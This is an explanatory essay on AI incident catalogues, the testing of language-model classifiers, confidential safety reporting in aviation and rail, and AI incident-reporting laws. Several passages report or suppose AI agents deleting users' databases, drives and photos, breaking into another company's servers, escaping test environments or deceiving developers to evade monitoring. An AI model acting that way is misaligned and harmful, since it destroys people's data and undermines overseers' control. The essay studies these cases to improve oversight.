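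An editor then decides whether the report describes an alleged harm, or near harm, in which an AI system is implicated. Editors don't have to establish that a claim is true before they record it, so many titles in the database include "reportedly" or "purportedly".

The editor also has to work out whether the event is already in the database. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear repellent at an Amazon site in New Jersey. According to one headline, 54 workers were treated, and according to another, 24 were sent to hospital. Someone counting articles might record two accidents, but the AIID puts both reports under one incident number so readers can compare them.

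Editors match new reports to existing incidents by hand, which Russo and colleagues consider a bottleneck. Using 815 incidents and 3,805 reports, they tested software that ranks existing incidents by how similar they are in meaning to a new report. Models that represent the meaning of a whole text performed best, and including the full description as well as the title improved the ranking scores by 15 to 25 percentage points. An editor would still make the final choice, but from a short list.

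The AI Incident Database (AIID) held more than 300 incidents after two years and 1,460 in May 2026. Atherton reports 108 new incident numbers for November 2025 to January 2026, 109 for February to April, and 148 for May to July. An entry listed under the AIID's *Chatbot developers* shows that the numbering has since passed 1,780, though incident numbers run slightly higher than the true total.

### Issues and variants

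Contributors also send in reports of dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. By 2022 the AI Incident Database had a backlog of these, including at least nine reports about facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians. The editors had not recorded an incident because none of the checkpoint reports described a known misidentification. An editor who considered the surveillance itself a privacy violation could have recorded one immediately.

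McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed a second category for such cases in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*. They called it an *issue*, meaning an alleged harm that has yet to happen or that nobody has yet detected. The checkpoint reports could enter the database as an issue, and editors could reclassify them as an incident if a misidentification came to light. The category might also encourage companies to disclose more. If a law penalised companies for hiding incidents, a company that was unsure about an event could report it before deciding whether it was an issue or an incident.

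If the checkpoint software misidentified one person, it would probably misidentify others. McGregor and colleagues call such repeats *variants*, meaning events with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as a known incident. An editor can file a variant under the original incident's number, so the fifth variant of the AIID's incident 36 becomes AIID:36.5. The prefix lets other organisations use their own numbering without confusion.

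Variants save editors a lot of work, but they mean that the number of incidents is not the number of harmful events. Some entries cover many events even without variants. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AIID for cases in 2025 where chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 12 entries. The model estimated that these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, nearly all from two entries about widespread problems.

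### Cases that editors find hard to record

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, draws on a review of more than 750 incidents to describe the kinds of cases that editors find hardest. One is harm without a clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty components came into use. The harm continued long after the accusations, as families fell into financial difficulty and lost children to foster care. An editor could record this as one incident or as thousands, and any single date would be partly arbitrary.

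Repeated accidents are hard to catalogue when the sources don't distinguish between them. For example, US regulators opened an investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal crashes. An editor who has only a report on the crashes as a group can't write a separate entry for each one.

Other harms fall on society more than on any identifiable person. The AIID has an entry on YouTube's recommendation system, which reportedly showed more videos about election fraud to users who already doubted the result. The videos may have damaged public debate, but it is hard to say that any one viewer was harmed. The AIID accepts such cases, but Paeth and colleagues consider them perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare.

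Some facts are impossible to recover, because a company may not have kept the logs and nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI system. Paeth and colleagues therefore expect gaps even where the law requires companies to report, and they recommend making the uncertainty visible. In one of the labelling schemes for the AIID, researchers mark each technical cause as known or potential and copy the passage that supports it.

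### The OECD's automated monitor

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) uses software for nearly all the work that volunteers and editors do at the AIID. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the daily process, which begins with Event Registry, a news platform that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event into clusters. About 1,000 clusters a day concern AI. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, removes those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.

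The models then classify each article in a cluster separately, and the cluster gets the most common label. For example, a cluster that first looks like an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe only a possible harm. Another model uses articles from up to three prominent outlets to write a title and summary and add details such as the type and severity of harm. Finally, the software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model checks whether the new event belongs with any of them.

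The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held 14,530 entries in May 2026, of which 9,218 were incidents and 5,312 were hazards. The total was about 17,629 in mid-September and about 19,011 on 12 November, an average of about 23 new entries a day between those last two dates. Some of these may be old events, because the OECD has also been applying its current method to older news.

The AIM is about ten times the size of the AIID, but much of the difference comes from its counting method. Articles can be added to an entry for only four days after the event. The OECD chose this period to capture the peak of press coverage and acknowledges that later articles are likely to be recorded as separate events. A death, the family's lawsuit a year later and the eventual settlement could therefore appear as three incidents.

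Mengesha and colleagues show how large this effect can be. They found 77 AIM entries for 2025 about US chatbots and self-harm, but removing duplicates and general stories about the problem left only three individual cases. The 12 matching entries in the AIID included six individual cases, so the smaller catalogue was the better source on this subject. The comparison covers only one kind of harm, and the AIM may have fewer duplicates for others, because lawsuits and commentary generate many later articles about this one.

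The AIM's hazards are also very varied. On 12 November 2026 they included a German start-up's $30 million funding round for military drone software, an Israeli company's new cruise missile, and a warning from a governor of the US Federal Reserve that AI could displace workers. Two entries covered suspicions that candidates had used smart glasses to cheat in the same South Korean accountancy exam. A self-steering missile is a condition that could lead to harm, but the governor's warning is only an opinion that such a condition exists. The number of hazards in the AIM therefore depends partly on how often prominent people publicly express worries about AI.

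### Testing the classifiers

Someone has to label incidents before anyone can count them by type or severity. When the AI Incident Database (AIID) held over 750 incidents, researchers had labelled only 214 under one of its two main schemes and 188 under the other. In April 2025 the AIID published researcher Simon Mylius's method for labelling incidents with a language model. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) now runs an AI Incident Tracker that applies such labels to AIID reports, and its results have appeared in *Time* magazine and the 2026 World Disasters Report.

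MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test that compared eight language models' labels for ten AI incidents with labels agreed on by two expert reviewers. The reviewers independently read the reports on each incident and classified it by the severity of ten types of harm, the risk level under the EU's AI Act, the cause, the general area of risk, and a narrower subcategory. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on a single answer for each label.

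For the two ratings that run from low to high, the researchers measured agreement with *quadratic weighted kappa*. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The measure weights disagreements by the square of their size, so a three-step difference counts nine times as much as a one-step difference.

Before their discussion, the two experts' agreement score was 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on the EU risk level. On severity, several models agreed with the final answers at least as well as the experts had first agreed with each other. On the EU risk level, four of the eight models scored below zero, which is worse than chance. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 study the mistakes and suggest clearer instructions. With these, it matched or exceeded the experts' level of agreement on all five classifications.

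This result probably overstates how well the models did. Each expert was compared with another individual's first opinion, while the models were compared with an answer reached after discussion had removed some individual errors. The researchers also improved the instructions on the same ten incidents they used to measure the improvement. With so few incidents, changing one label can move a score by ten percentage points. MIT plans a larger study and will set aside some incidents to test the new instructions.

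The experts' disagreement about severity matters more for early warning than the ranking of the models. If two experts often disagree about how severe an incident was, an analyst can't easily set a minimum severity for AI incidents, as seismologists do for earthquakes. The choice of model also adds variation. When the researchers ran each model three times on the same incidents, Opus 4.6's labels were consistent 94% of the time on average, compared with only 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5. With a model as inconsistent as Haiku 4.5, an apparent change in the severity of incidents could come from rerunning the model.

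### The Kosovo cluster

An editor's choice of what to research can also change the apparent pattern of harm. Of the 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July 2026, 15 concern Kosovo, a country of about 1.6 million people. They include fake airport videos of voters arriving from abroad, some to support the prime minister and others to oppose him, and invented street interviews before the June election. Seven of the 15 took place before May.

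The Kosovo cluster comes partly from Atherton's search back through the local press. Political influence operations was the second-largest of the batch's ten categories, with 25 entries, but 14 of those were from the Kosovo cluster. Without them, the category would have had 11 entries and tied for sixth place.

| Category, May–July 2026 | All entries | Without Kosovo |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 27 | 26 |
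| Political influence operations | 25 | 11 |
| Errors in legal and other formal records | 19 | 19 |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 18 | 18 |
| Synthetic sexual abuse | 12 | 12 |

The previous batch had 16 entries in a similar political category. From that batch to this one, the count either rose by more than half or fell by nearly a third, depending on whether Kosovo is included. Neither comparison is reliable, because Atherton also searched Balkan news for the earlier batch.

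In the same post, Atherton warns readers not to treat the concentrations in the batch as measures of how often harms occurred in a country or during the three months, because they partly reflect what the editors researched. He also defends the search because it preserved local cases that the international press had largely ignored. Both points are right. The Kosovo entries are useful to anyone studying how people use fake videos in a small country's election, but they don't show whether Kosovo has more of these videos than its neighbours.

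### What the catalogues are good for

The main strength of an open catalogue is its variety. The AIID includes incidents that few people listing AI risks in advance would have thought of, such as a navigation system sending a double-decker bus towards a low bridge, injuring seven people, and a fake photograph misleading the authorities searching for an escaped wolf.

Editors can also spot groups of similar cases. In the batch for February to April 2026, Atherton pointed out a cluster of failures by AI agents. It included the DataTalks.Club and PocketOS deletions, an agent that erased a user's entire drive while trying to clear a cache, and another that deleted 15 years of family photographs while tidying a desktop. Seven cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they are enough to warn other engineers. The PocketOS deletion happened on 24 April and had an incident number by the end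 of the month, so the AIID's long average delays don't apply to every case.

Keeping several reports on an incident together gives readers context that a single summary would lose. The AIID's entry on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes had 18 reports when McGregor described it in 2021, and people still disagreed about how much the technology or human factors were to blame. Readers can follow that disagreement in the sources instead of relying on an editor's verdict.

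Because the records are public, other people can analyse them without asking a company for data. Anyone can download the entire AIID. The AIM limits downloads to 100 results at a time, but the OECD itself has used it to study trends. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) groups the reports into 14 themes and tracks how press attention moves between them. An August 2026 post by the AIID describes matching past incidents to a planned use of AI, which is close to what McGregor originally wanted product managers to do.

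The people who run these catalogues acknowledge their limits. Atherton says the record captures only a fraction of what happens, most of which goes unreported. The OECD says its monitor probably covers only a subset of incidents and hazards worldwide and does not independently verify the news reports. Press coverage also favours sudden, dramatic harms in English-speaking countries. Mengesha and colleagues still regard the catalogues as a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so much goes unreported that even a catalogue with duplicates is unlikely to exceed the true total.

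A lower bound can show that a kind of failure happens, but it can stay almost flat while the true number rises. Near misses are especially likely to be absent. When a server refuses an agent's command to delete a database, no customer complains and no journalist writes about it, so volunteers have nothing to submit.

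## The case for confidential reports protected from punishment

The engineer who set an AI agent's permissions may be the only person who notices that the agent's delete command was refused. That engineer may also know why it happened, perhaps because they left a password in a file the agent could read. A report would help other companies that use the same agent, but it would also expose the engineer's mistake. People in this position have good reason to keep quiet unless they can report safely.

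Supporters of confidential reporting take as their model the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since 1976. NASA's *ASRS*, a paper making the case for such systems, argues that the best way to learn why people acted as they did is to ask them. Most will answer if they know their names will stay secret and nobody will use the answer to punish them.

### The crash of TWA Flight 514

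On 1 December 1974 a storm diverted TWA Flight 514 to Dulles Airport, near Washington. A controller cleared the crew for the approach, and they took this to mean they could immediately descend to 1,800 feet, an altitude that was safe only closer to the airport. The plane hit a ridge about 25 nautical miles west of Dulles, killing all 92 people on board.

Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same clearance at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. They discovered the mistake after landing and reported it to their company, which warned its own pilots. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for passing such details to other airlines. Linda Connell, who directed the ASRS until 2018, gives a slightly different account in *Safety through confidentiality*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots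 Association. She says United had also told the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which didn't know what to do with the information.

The FAA had already tried to collect reports of near collisions, under a scheme that ran from 1968 to 1971 and is described in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980). The FAA withdrew its promise of immunity after about a year, reports fell sharply, and the scheme closed. In 1975 the FAA tried again, with a form promising no disciplinary action for incidents reported within five days. Connell says it received no reports in six months, but the true number may have been slightly above zero, since Eisenbraun says reports later increased about tenfold under NASA.

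Pilots and controllers did not trust the FAA with their reports. Many believed it had manipulated or left out data from an earlier joint study of near collisions. The pilots' union said the FAA could not be the recipient and proposed NASA, which had experts on human error and no power to punish anyone. Billings, one of the founders of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) at NASA, reported that it received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 alerts in its first quarter. Of the 108 alerts that drew a response, 70 led to some action.

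The FAA's failed scheme and NASA's successful one both offered immunity, so having reports go to NASA instead of the FAA probably mattered a great deal. But the FAA had also negotiated with the main aviation organisations, which agreed to recommend the new scheme to their members once they were promised that the database would leave out airline names and aircraft models.

### What happens to a report

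Suppose a pilot accidentally descends below the altitude a controller assigned. To qualify for immunity under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the pilot must send NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware, or should have become aware, of it. The form has a strip for the pilot's name and contact details, which NASA date-stamps and returns as a receipt without keeping a copy.

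Two analysts read each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. They group reports about the same event into one record and may telephone the pilot for missing details before returning the strip. For reports that go into the public database, an analyst classifies the event and removes anything that could identify the people involved, often replacing the airport's code with the invented code "ZZZ". NASA then destroys the original. Only about 7% of reports reach the public database, Connell says, though NASA keeps a broad classification of every report.

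If a report reveals a hazard, NASA can alert whoever can fix it, but it can't order them to act. In one early case, a controller at Las Vegas directed a pilot to fly at 3,500 feet on a moonless night, in an area where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. This was the second report of such an incident, which suggested the problem was not one pilot's confusion. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures.

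A pilot who reports a violation to NASA has two protections. First, the FAA may not ask NASA for the report or use it to penalise anyone for breaking aviation rules. Second, the FAA will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they can prove they reported in time, even if it learns of the violation another way, such as from a controller. In that case, it can still investigate and record a finding.

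This immunity does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or events that reveal a lack of competence, or anyone the FAA has found to have broken the rules in the previous five years. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. The FAA says that NASA has never breached the confidentiality of other reports.

By April 2026 the ASRS had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 250 reports. Immunity isn't the only reason people file reports, since Connell estimates that about 42% of reports involve no broken rules.

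NASA acknowledges that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of what happens, and says nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. The best evidence for its value is therefore the individual fixes it has led to. For example, pilots reported that the mirrors of a solar power plant in the California desert were blinding them, and the mirrors were repositioned after the ASRS issued an alert.

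### Why most US railways stayed out

The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates safety on US railways, began a similar scheme in 2007, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS). A "close call" is a near miss or unsafe condition. NASA has handled the reports since 2010. But only 23 of nearly 800 railways belonged in August 2022, according to *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO. These members employed about 23% of eligible workers and included none of the seven largest freight railways.

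| | Aviation (ASRS) | Railways (C3RS) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Anyone | Workers whose railway has signed an agreement |
| Usual deadline for protection | Ten days | Three working days |
| What the reporter avoids | The regulator's fines and licence suspensions | The employer's discipline, loss of certification and the regulator's penalties |
| Who looks for a remedy | The FAA and others whom NASA alerts | A team of managers, workers and a federal inspector at each railway |

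The FAA could offer pilots immunity from its own penalties without the airlines' consent. Under C3RS, however, the employer gives up some of its power to discipline workers, so each railway has to sign an agreement with the regulator and any unions involved. Managers had to see enough benefit in the scheme to accept that loss.

Many railways did not join the confidential reporting scheme. GAO interviewed 14 of them, and ten said they already had their own reporting systems. Six objected to the protection from discipline, and three of them worried that workers would file reports to escape punishment. Five complained of delay, because NASA waits at least 30 days before passing on a report to protect the worker's identity, though it can warn a railway of an urgent danger within about five days. Five also doubted that the reports would stay confidential, which is hardest to ensure on a small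 railway where everyone knows who was on duty.

The rail unions generally supported C3RS, as the aviation organisations had supported the ASRS. The unions told Fortune (2024) that workers were reluctant to use the railways' own hotlines because they feared retribution. If so, the hotlines are a poor substitute for C3RS, even if managers can act on the calls quickly. The freight railways wanted to limit protection for repeat offenders, and their trade group said that aviation workers could face discipline for reporting the same violation twice in five years. The FAA's rule is narrower than that, because a pilot loses immunity over an earlier FAA finding of a violation, not over an earlier report.

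Seven of the eight C3RS railways that GAO interviewed said the scheme had revealed problems they hadn't known about, such as trains breaking a temporary speed limit. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reports that studies found about 20% fewer accidents among participants, although railways that volunteer for such a scheme may also be doing other things to improve safety. Smaller railways had fewer reports to learn from, and one received only a single report in about three years. Some reports on larger railways, including one that said only "I was speeding", had too little detail to be useful.

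In March 2023, after a train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, and spilled toxic chemicals, all the largest freight railways promised to join the Federal Railroad Administration's Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS). By September 2025 none had fully joined, although two were running trials. The agency's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) examined a trial at three terminals of one large railway. Workers doubted that their reports would stay confidential or that they would be protected from discipline. The trial was due to last only 12 months, and the railway had ended earlier safety initiatives after a year, so workers had little reason to expect this one to continue.

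The terminals in the trial also failed to share what they learned. A team at one terminal found that outdated terminology was causing a safety problem and corrected it there. When the evaluators asked, the team agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem, but nobody had passed the correction on. Similarly, United's 1974 warning had gone only to its own pilots.

### Who would report AI failures

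AI engineers are in a position more like that of railway workers than pilots. Pilots need a licence to work, so the FAA's promise not to suspend it is valuable to them. Most AI engineers need no licence and are more likely to fear being fired, or being sued for revealing company secrets. A regulator's promise to waive its own penalties would not protect them from either. Their employers would have to agree to protect them, or a law would have to require it.

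Companies could also report failures. A developer can see how its model behaves for thousands of customers, which no single engineer or customer can. But its lawyers may worry that a frank report will become evidence in a lawsuit, and its managers may not want to tell competitors about a weakness. According to NASA, when airlines run reporting schemes for their own staff, legal liability can distort an investigation, and a company may suppress useful information that would put it at a disadvantage. AI developers would face the same temptations in a scheme they ran for one another, so they would probably want a legal guarantee that courts and regulators could not use their reports against them.

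Customers also hold some of the information about a failure. The owner of PocketOS could say exactly what the agent deleted, but only Anthropic could examine the model, and only the cloud provider could explain why its servers accepted the command. Wei and Heim expect knowledge of AI failures to be spread across different groups in this way. They point to the FAA, which has at least eight voluntary schemes for different aviation jobs, and to pesticides, where farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres all contribute information. An AI scheme could have separate forms for engineers, companies and users, with analysts who connect their reports of the same event.

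### A neutral recipient for AI

The main candidate in US proposals is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards and does not regulate companies. Bills introduced in Congress in 2024 proposed setting up or exploring voluntary reporting systems there, as Wei and Heim note, but none had become law by July 2025. Much like NASA in 1976, NIST has the advantage of technical knowledge without the power to punish. But choosing NIST would not be enough to win people's trust, since most railways stayed out of C3RS even though NASA was involved in it too.

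A non-profit could start sooner, but it couldn't grant immunity from punishment by an employer or a court, and it might struggle to get companies to take part. Wei and Heim observe that most of the leading contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, and that independent databases often lack the information needed to learn from a failure.

Removing identities would be harder in AI than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft, so naming the type reveals little about who made a mistake. The ASRS began by leaving out aircraft models, but by 2023 NASA was searching its reports for a particular fault on the Boeing 737. The name of an AI model identifies its developer. An analyst could remove the name, but then other customers couldn't tell whether the warning applies to them. Keeping it gives the company less reason to cooperate, because the report identifies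 the company even if the engineer remains anonymous.

Competition adds to the difficulty. Airlines compete too, but they use the same airports and fly over the same mountains, so United's near miss was relevant to TWA. AI developers build different models and may see less to gain from a rival's reports. The companies that use these models have more in common, since a fault in one popular coding agent can affect thousands of them. It may be better to start a reporting system with these companies than with the developers.

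There are too many of these companies to recruit through separate agreements, as C3RS did with railways. C3RS took 15 years to reach 23 railways, and AI has far more than 800 deployers. A scheme open to anyone, like the ASRS, would avoid that delay, but it would still need people whom potential reporters trust to vouch for it. In aviation, the pilots' union was strong enough to reject the FAA as the recipient of reports and then help bring its members into the new scheme. Few AI engineers belong to a union, so a professional society or a group of large customers might have to take on that role.

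### Learning and punishment

Critics object that confidential reporting lets companies and careless workers escape the consequences of their actions. The head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, made this argument in 1979 when he tried to abolish the immunity that came with an ASRS report. "Freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another," he said. At the time, if one person reported an incident promptly, everyone involved was protected, even if other people had seen the violation. Bond said this immunity had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the FAA had completed 324. At least one airline gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to breaking a rule.

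Aviation groups admitted some people abused the system but thought the value of the information outweighed the abuse. John Burton, the congressman whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, examined the blocked cases and found that about 28% had failed because the FAA did not, or could not, check with NASA within the 45 days allowed. In another 40% he found faults in the FAA's own equipment or procedures. So immunity was blocking some of the FAA's cases, but probably far fewer than Bond claimed.

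The two sides compromised. Immunity would cover only the person who filed the report, who would have to prove they had filed it, and anyone with an earlier violation would not qualify. The FAA could still investigate and record a finding even when it could not impose a penalty. The ASRS had been receiving a little over 5,000 reports a year before the change, and in 2023 it received 106,087. Some of that growth comes from airlines that now forward reports from their own schemes, but the narrower immunity clearly did not ruin the system.

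Wei and Heim conclude from other industries that learning and accountability usually need separate systems. People won't send frank accounts of their mistakes to an office that might fine them for them. Aviation also holds people responsible outside its confidential reporting system, ASRS. The FAA can act on evidence it finds itself, accident investigators examine crashes, and an ASRS report does not replace any report the law requires.

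Under similar rules, an AI scheme would accept an engineer's account of a delete command that was refused, but would not protect a company whose agent had destroyed customers' records. The destruction of records would need to go to a body that can investigate and impose penalties. Without such a body, companies could report a failure confidentially and say they had dealt with it, while its victims learned nothing. Companies would also have less reason to report, because immunity is of little use to a company that faces no penalty.

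## The case for reporting required by law

A company that reports a serious failure of its AI system risks lawsuits, lost customers and bad press, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Supporters of compulsory reporting therefore expect companies to disclose too little. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) makes a similar argument on its page for collecting AI incident reports, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office acknowledges that the major developers already publish safety plans voluntarily, but says that not all developers report consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

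Voluntary disclosure can also put the most open companies at a disadvantage. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a company volunteering details attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet. A legal duty to report puts both in the same position, if someone checks that they comply.

An authority that receives every company's reports can also compare them. Suppose six developers each find that an agent has escaped its test environment through the same piece of software. Each might fix the flaw and assume the escape was bad luck. An official who read all six reports would see that they involved the same software and could warn its other users.

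Companies can overlook many incidents when nothing prompts them to look. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that other developers then quickly found similar incidents that they had not previously discovered or disclosed.

### The model of drugs and medical devices

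In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine its maker had sold without safety testing. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring manufacturers to provide evidence of safety before selling a drug. In 1962 it required them to report harmful reactions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, propose a similar system for AI, called *adverse event reporting*. A government body would collect specified information about harmful events and near misses through mandatory and voluntary reports.

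Drug manufacturers must report problems to the FDA, while reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients. If a doctor tells a manufacturer that a patient had a seizure after taking its drug, the company has to tell the FDA. Most reports therefore reach the FDA through manufacturers, even when somebody else noticed the problem. For medical devices, importers and hospitals have to report as well as manufacturers. The FDA can use these reports to compare similar products and seek a new warning label or a recall.

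Under these rules, an event triggers the report, so a company doesn't first have to decide how dangerous its product is. Gailmard and colleagues contrast this with companies' reports to financial regulators, which rely on the companies' own risk assessments.

Even this system misses some harmful effects. A group of academic researchers who began investigating drug reactions in 1998 found harmful effects of cancer drugs and anticoagulants that neither clinical trials nor the reporting system had detected. Failures of AI systems may be even harder to detect through reports, because the person affected has to recognise that something went wrong. That can be harder than noticing a seizure, since a rejected job applicant, for example, may never learn that software made the decision.

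### One break-in under five rules

Suppose a developer is testing an agent on its own computers. The agent runs on a very large model that the developer already sells worldwide. The agent finds a flaw in the test environment, reaches the internet, breaks into another company's servers and copies some source code. Engineers stop it two days later. Nobody is hurt, and repairs cost $200,000.

| Rule | Must the developer report it? | Recipient and deadline for reportable events | Would the public learn of it? |
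|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | No | National authority, within 2, 10 or 15 days | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (most capable general-purpose models) | Probably, as the European Commission reads the law | The EU's AI Office, "without undue delay" | Only if the company or the AI Office chose to publish |
| California, SB 53 | Probably not | Cal OES, within 15 days | No |
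| New York, RAISE Act | Probably not | The state, within 72 hours | No |
| China, 2023 rules on generative AI | No | The relevant authorities, with no fixed number of days | No |

**The European Union.** Article 73 applies to the providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They have to report a *serious incident*, which the Act defines as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

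- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under Article 73, incidents must be reported within two days for disrupted infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for most other cases (Sidhu and colleagues). Near misses do not have to be reported. The agent in the example is not a high-risk system, so Article 73 does not apply to it. The duty was originally due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, to as late as December 2027 for most of them.

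Article 55 has applied since August 2025 and covers the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It uses the same definition of a serious incident, although legislators wrote that definition for finished products, not the models inside them. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that "property" in the Act seems to mean physical objects, so copying source code, as in the break-in, may not count as damage to property.

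The Commission, which enforces this part of the Act, has tried to fill the gap. Its guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents, and so does a voluntary code of practice for developers. Neither document binds a court or defines how bad a breach must be to count as "serious". The Institute argues that both documents cover attacks by a model as well as attacks on one, partly because the guidelines mention a model copying itself out of a secure environment.

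The result could also differ if the agent had run on an unreleased model. The Act mainly covers models on the EU market, and lawyers disagree about how far it applies to a company's internal work. Developers usually use their most capable models internally before releasing them, so this gap affects the systems outsiders know least about.

**California.** SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers must report four kinds of *critical safety incident*:

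- Somebody gains access to a model's weights without permission, or changes or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to produce such behaviour.

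A *catastrophic risk* involves a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The break-in is the kind of cyberattack the law describes, but its $200,000 cost is one five-thousandth of the $1 billion minimum.

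The remaining category is deception, and Arnold and Llerena find it uncertain whether a very similar event meets any of its conditions. The agent may have tricked its developer, or it may just have used every available means to finish its task. The test measured hacking skill, but its designers did not intend to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet is a materially increased catastrophic risk, because one break-in with limited losses is far less severe than 50 deaths.

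A small change in the facts would make it clearer whether the developer had to report the incident. The developer would have had to report a loss of control if the agent had disabled a hospital's equipment and one patient had been hurt. If the agent had instead copied the developer's own unreleased model to a stranger's server without anyone being hurt, the developer might not have had to tell the state.

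A developer must report a reportable incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The text of the law, as published by Counsel Stack, requires the report to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the model was being used internally. A developer that learns more later can amend its report but doesn't have to.

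The public can't obtain these reports under California's public-records law. Cal OES will instead publish anonymised totals each year, beginning in 2027. The state may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and some state agencies. But the Institute for Law & AI notes that the law doesn't authorise the state to send them to other developers exposed to the same failure. A flaw that one developer reported could therefore remain unknown to the others, much as TWA's pilots never heard about United's near miss in 1974.

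An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have covered incidents with at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final version uses California's definition, as does a law in Illinois, so the break-in probably wouldn't qualify in any of the three states. New York's reporting deadline is shorter, at 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The amended law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and creates an office called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the rules.

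In China, rules in force since August 2023 require companies that offer generative AI services to give users a way to report problems and to tell the government about "illegal content", according to Wei and Heim. The duty to tell the government concerns what a system writes or shows to the public, so it doesn't cover an agent's actions in an internal test. If an agent broke into another company's systems during such a test, that company might have to report the break-in under China's general cybersecurity law.

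The PocketOS deletion would probably fall outside all five rules too. It injured nobody, damaged no physical property and cost far less than $1 billion, and the agent made no reported attempt to deceive Anthropic.

### How much should companies have to report?

Supporters of mandatory reporting disagree about how serious an event must be before the law requires a report. Gailmard and colleagues would start with a short list of severe events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches, and leave the rest to voluntary reporting. They argue that broad criteria produce inconsistent reports and overwhelm officials with trivial ones. Lawmakers can expand the list later. California has amended its data breach law several times, for instance to add biometric identifiers such as fingerprints.

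Industry groups object to the burden of even the present rules. The Chamber of Progress, a trade association, complained that SB 53 made developers prepare for "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms," as the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025) reported. But the state would learn very little from a law that covered only demonstrable harm because, as Arnold and Llerena observe, governments already hear about events that kill many people or cause enormous damage.

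Dixon and Frase, two researchers who have proposed a national reporting system for the United States, use a broader definition of incident that includes near misses. The case for this is strong when only luck separates a near miss from a disaster. For example, an agent that escapes its test environment and finds nothing worth attacking has shown the same weakness as one that escapes and attacks a hospital.

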